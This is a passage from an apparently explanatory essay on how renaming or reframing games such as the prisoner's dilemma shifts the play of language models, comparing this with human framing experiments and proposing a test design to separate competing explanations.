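GPT-4 is the clearest counterexample to the five-step argument. Changing the story changed its play almost completely, yet it followed the payoffs in the business story. The case that GPT-3.5 misunderstood the game is stronger, because it mostly defected even in the harmony game. A rewording test alone can't distinguish the two models.

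A model's place in the table also depends on which rewording the tester uses. With fully neutral wording, Mistral-Nemo did respond to the swapped payoffs.

Some well-known results can't be assigned to a cell yet. Qwen3-8B, which accepted all 540 offers in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games, clearly belongs on the right, but the fixed schedule of offers didn't include reworded versions. R1-Distill belongs on the left because it found the right threshold, but it completed only one to seven runs of each changed prompt it reached, too few to judge how steady it is.

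### Four explanations

The following single-round dilemma, which also appears in a human experiment described below, helps to separate the possible causes of a shift.

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 50 | 5 |
| You defect | 80 | 20 |

Play may shift because training has taught the model to favour words such as "cooperate", which people mostly use with approval. In the strongest form of this explanation, the model chooses the word before any comparison of payoffs can affect its choice. It should then keep choosing the word after the payoffs attached to it have changed, even when it already knows the other player's move. The large drops in cooperation after Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed "Cooperate" to "Circle" fit this explanation.

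Both players read the same words, so a friendly frame can be a good reason to expect the other player to cooperate. This matters to a player who dislikes exploiting a cooperator. If that dislike is worth 40 points, defecting against a cooperator is worth 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 50 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector still earns 20, compared with 5 for cooperating. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 5 + 45p on average and defecting is worth 20 + 20p, so cooperating is better when p is above 60%. A frame that raises p from 50% to 70% would therefore lead this player to cooperate instead of defect, with no change in the player's values.

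If this explanation is right, the model's stated expectations should change along with its play, and the shift in play should disappear once the model knows what the other player has done. The player may also infer from the frame which norm applies. A norm about what people usually do works like any other expectation. But a norm about what people ought to do can still affect a player who knows the other's move, so in a test its effect would look like a change in values.

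The frame may change how much the player minds exploiting somebody. If that dislike is worth only 20 points in a business story, defecting against a cooperator is still worth 60, and the player always defects. If it is worth 40 in a story about neighbours, the player cooperates whenever it expects cooperation. A language model may also take the frame as a description of whom to portray, and choose as it predicts an executive or a neighbour would. The story can also bring in effects on people outside the game. Cobben and colleagues think their models cooperated more in stories than with bare payoffs partly because the models considered such outside consequences, which appeared in their reasoning. All these explanations predict that the shift persists when the player knows the other player's move.

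**Unstable output.** Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a model's play under a frame as a distribution, estimated by asking the same question many times and counting each answer. The estimate has chance error, and the distribution itself can also be easy to disturb. If a model is close to indifferent between moves, a trivial edit can have a large effect. An edit that multiplies the odds of cooperation by 2.7 raises a cooperation rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. If instability causes the shifts, they should have no consistent direction and be as large for a meaningless paraphrase as for a new story. They should also shrink when one move has a much higher payoff than the other.

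In Robinson and Burden's experiment, GPT-4o and Llama both cooperated most with allies and least with enemies over thousands of stories, which instability can't explain. Instability remains a plausible explanation when a study compares only one pair of prompts. Several of the four causes may also act at once.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

People's play also shifts with framing, and economists and psychologists have studied why for decades. In 2004, Liberman, Samuels and Ross reported two experiments in which only the name of the game changed. In one, 48 male American college students played seven rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". In the other, 40 Israeli pilot trainees played the "Bursa Game", named after the stock exchange, or the "Kommuna Game". In both experiments, players cooperated significantly more under the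 communal name.

The students' peers had selected them for how likely they seemed to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who cooperated. The game's name mattered far more than observers expected. The pilot trainees predicted that others would cooperate more in the Kommuna Game, while their instructors predicted no such difference.

These results fit more than one of the explanations. The trainees may have cooperated because they expected cooperation, or the name may have made them want to cooperate and then assume that others did too. Trainees who expected cooperation in the first round tended to cooperate in the Kommuna Game but not in the Bursa Game. Different choices from the same expectation would point to different values if the game had only one round, but it had seven, so the two groups may have expected different things in later rounds.

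Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tried to separate beliefs from values. They used a single round, labelled the options A and B, and paid real money in Swedish kronor according to the table above. They called the game the "Stock Market Game" or the "Community Game", and 448 students made decisions. In half of the conditions, both members of a pair chose. In the others, a computer chose for one member, who was paid without learning about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name, but the person deciding wasn't told this rate. The table shows the cooperation rates in per cent.

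| Who chose the other player's move | Stock Market Game | Community Game | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other player | 26.4 | 44.9 | 18.5 |
| A computer | 26.8 | 28.7 | 1.9 |

The communal name did not raise cooperation with the passive player, who still received the money, which suggests that it did not simply make people more generous. The simplest account based on beliefs doesn't fit either, because the computer copied real players, so anyone who expected more cooperation in the Community Game should have expected it from the computer too. Ellingsen and colleagues favour a model in which people are generous only to someone who would otherwise end up with less and whom they do not believe to be selfish. People can't tell from a computer's cooperative move whether the person it plays for is selfish.

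A second experiment, with 137 decision-makers, tested another possibility, that people cooperate to look good. This time the passive player saw the game and the decision-maker's choice. The game's name still made no significant difference, so a wish to impress the other player probably wasn't the cause.

In the third experiment, with 272 participants, the players moved one after the other. Second movers stated what they would do if the first mover cooperated and if the first mover defected. They didn't have to guess the first mover's choice, so the name could affect them only through their values. The name made no significant difference to their answers or to the first movers' choices. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names mainly help people coordinate by changing what they expect of each other.

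The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The test comparing the two differences in the table gave a p-value of 2.8%, but it was one-sided, and a two-sided test would just miss the usual 5% threshold. The third experiment had only about 68 second movers per name, so its margin of error was up to 17 points either way. It could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 14-point shift, from 20.7% to 34.6%, that the name produced in simultaneous choices at the same school, the Stockholm School of Economics. The sequential game also took place two to three years later, after the financial crisis, which may have changed what students associated with the stock market. Ellingsen and colleagues call for one experiment that compares both orders of play.

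Asking second movers to answer for both cases removes guesswork, but it may also change which norm they follow. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* reports that this procedure moves people from a norm of giving half towards a norm of matching the other player. The procedure could therefore have replaced whatever norm the name suggested.

Other experiments support a role for beliefs but don't settle the matter. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) had players choose how much money to transfer, either from themselves to the other player or from the other player to themselves. The payoffs were the same in both versions, and the instructions avoided "give" and "take". In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high when players sent money, and they also expected more cooperation from each other. In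 the dictator game, where players have no opponent's move to predict, neither behaviour nor beliefs changed significantly.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found mixed effects of framing in public goods games, though people's preferences and beliefs both predicted how much they contributed. Averages can also hide differences between people. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013) report in *Gender differences in social framing effects* that women were highly sensitive to the social frame in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and men were not. In an experiment by Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, a communal name failed to raise contributions, apparently because the participants had a low opinion of their own community.

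### When the words carry value

The name of a game and the names of its moves may affect play in different ways. Most of the evidence that framing changes players' beliefs about others comes from changing the title or the direction of a transfer, but loaded names for the moves also affect people who don't have to predict anyone's behaviour. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review several such cases. In one, a person divides money among three people, either equally or so that the total is larger. More people choose the equal split when it is called "more fair" than when it is called "less generous". Responders in the ultimatum game refuse an offer more often when the option is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff". They already know the offer, so they can't be learning about it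 from the wording.

Capraro and colleagues conclude that people have language-based preferences, which depend on how the actions are described as well as on the money. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise argues that utilities must account for the language describing the actions. On this view, two versions with the same payoffs may be different games for the player, and it may be rational to play them differently.

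The evidence from humans is also mixed. Some researchers found that dictators were more generous when the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it, but several others failed to replicate this. Capraro and colleagues see more agreement that morally loaded wording has an effect.

Language-based preferences can explain any change in play if words may have any value. A model that cooperates when the cooperative option is called "Circle" but defects when it is called "Square" can be said to prefer the word "Circle". The explanation becomes testable if a word is worth a fixed number of points. In the dilemma above, defecting against a known cooperator gains 30 points. A player who values the word "cooperate" at 40 points should give up that gain but not a gain of 44. The tester can estimate the word's value from one payoff table and use it to predict play in another.

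In the earlier formula, the gain in points needed to offset the word's effect is b divided by a. A large enough gain can also offset a learned habit whose effect just adds to that of the payoffs, so behaviour alone can't distinguish such a habit from a value. If a is zero, no gain is large enough to change the choice, and the model isn't weighing the word against the points.

### Playing like a person

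A model's play can shift in the same way as people's but through a different process, so the similarity is not enough to excuse the shift as human. For example, a model could reproduce the effect of the two game names in Liberman, Samuels and Ross's famous experiment because it has read about them.

Bin Tareaf's comparison with human data suggests that matching a human average is not enough to show that a model grasps the game. Average cooperation in human prisoner's dilemma studies lies between 20% and 50%, and none of the twelve language models fell in that range. A Roth–Erev learner did, cooperating 42% of the time, although it is only a short program that tends to repeat moves that scored well before and is given no description of the game. In the public goods game, Qwen3-14B matched the human average in the first round by contributing half of its points, but it still contributed half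 in the last round, when people have usually cut their contributions to about 15%.

Playing like a person can even be a mistake. In the altered ultimatum game, Qwen3-32B lost points by using a human-like threshold, while R1-Distill played less like a person and got the answer right. People's own shifts may also sometimes come from confusion, so a model that shifts the same way does not necessarily understand the game.

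A human-like framing effect is desirable in a model used to simulate people, and a model that followed the payoffs perfectly would be a poor stand-in. But the human rate is irrelevant when testing whether a model can find the best move under new rules.

### The Stockholm experiment with a model

Ellingsen and colleagues' design could separate most of the four explanations in a language model. The tester would use their payoffs and run three settings, each under a communal and a commercial name:

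- The model and another player choose at the same time.
- A computer chooses for the other player and cooperates with a stated probability, such as 40%.
- The model moves second and knows what the other player did.

Stating the computer's probability fixes a weakness of the original, where people had to guess it. The last setting is also cleaner with a model, because the tester can show it a cooperative move in one conversation and a defection in another. Asking for both answers at once might suggest that it should match the other player's move.

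| Explanation | Both choose at once | Computer with a stated probability | Other player's move known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned response to words | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Evidence about the other player | Shift | No shift | No shift |
| Different values or role | Shift | Shift | Shift, at least after cooperation |
| Unstable output | No consistent direction | No consistent direction | No consistent direction |

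The moves need neutral names, with name and position balanced as in the earlier four-version test, and the order of the payoff sentences should vary too. A model can then cooperate more in the Community Game only if it works out from the payoffs which move is cooperative. A consistent shift would therefore be evidence that the model uses the payoffs, the opposite of what the five-step argument concludes.

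A learned response and a change in values predict nearly the same pattern of play, so the tester should also vary the temptation to defect. Raising the lone defector's payoff from 80 to 94 points increases the gain from betraying a known cooperator from 30 points to 44. If the extra cooperation under the communal name disappears at some payoff in that range, the model is weighing the frame against points. If the extra cooperation stays the same throughout, the wording is probably overriding the comparison of payoffs.

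The two original names are too well known to use alone. A tester could add pairs such as "Neighbours Game" and "Traders Game" and see whether the effect is larger for the famous pair. Leaving out the name doesn't provide a neutral baseline, because players bring their own associations. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that, for people in a public goods game, these associations can act much like a label. The tester should also ask, in a separate conversation under each name, how likely the other player is to cooperate.

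With 400 independent answers per name in each setting, the margin of error is about 7 points for a shift and 10 for the difference between two shifts. That is precise enough to detect an effect like the one in Stockholm, unless the model already cooperates almost always or almost never.

No one appears to have published a run of this full design on a language model. The closest study is *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which had models play a sequential prisoner's dilemma. It recorded what each model would do when moving first, what it would do after the other player cooperated or defected, and what it believed the other player would do. Running that setup under two different names for the game, and adding the version with simultaneous moves and the version with a computer, would complete the experiment.
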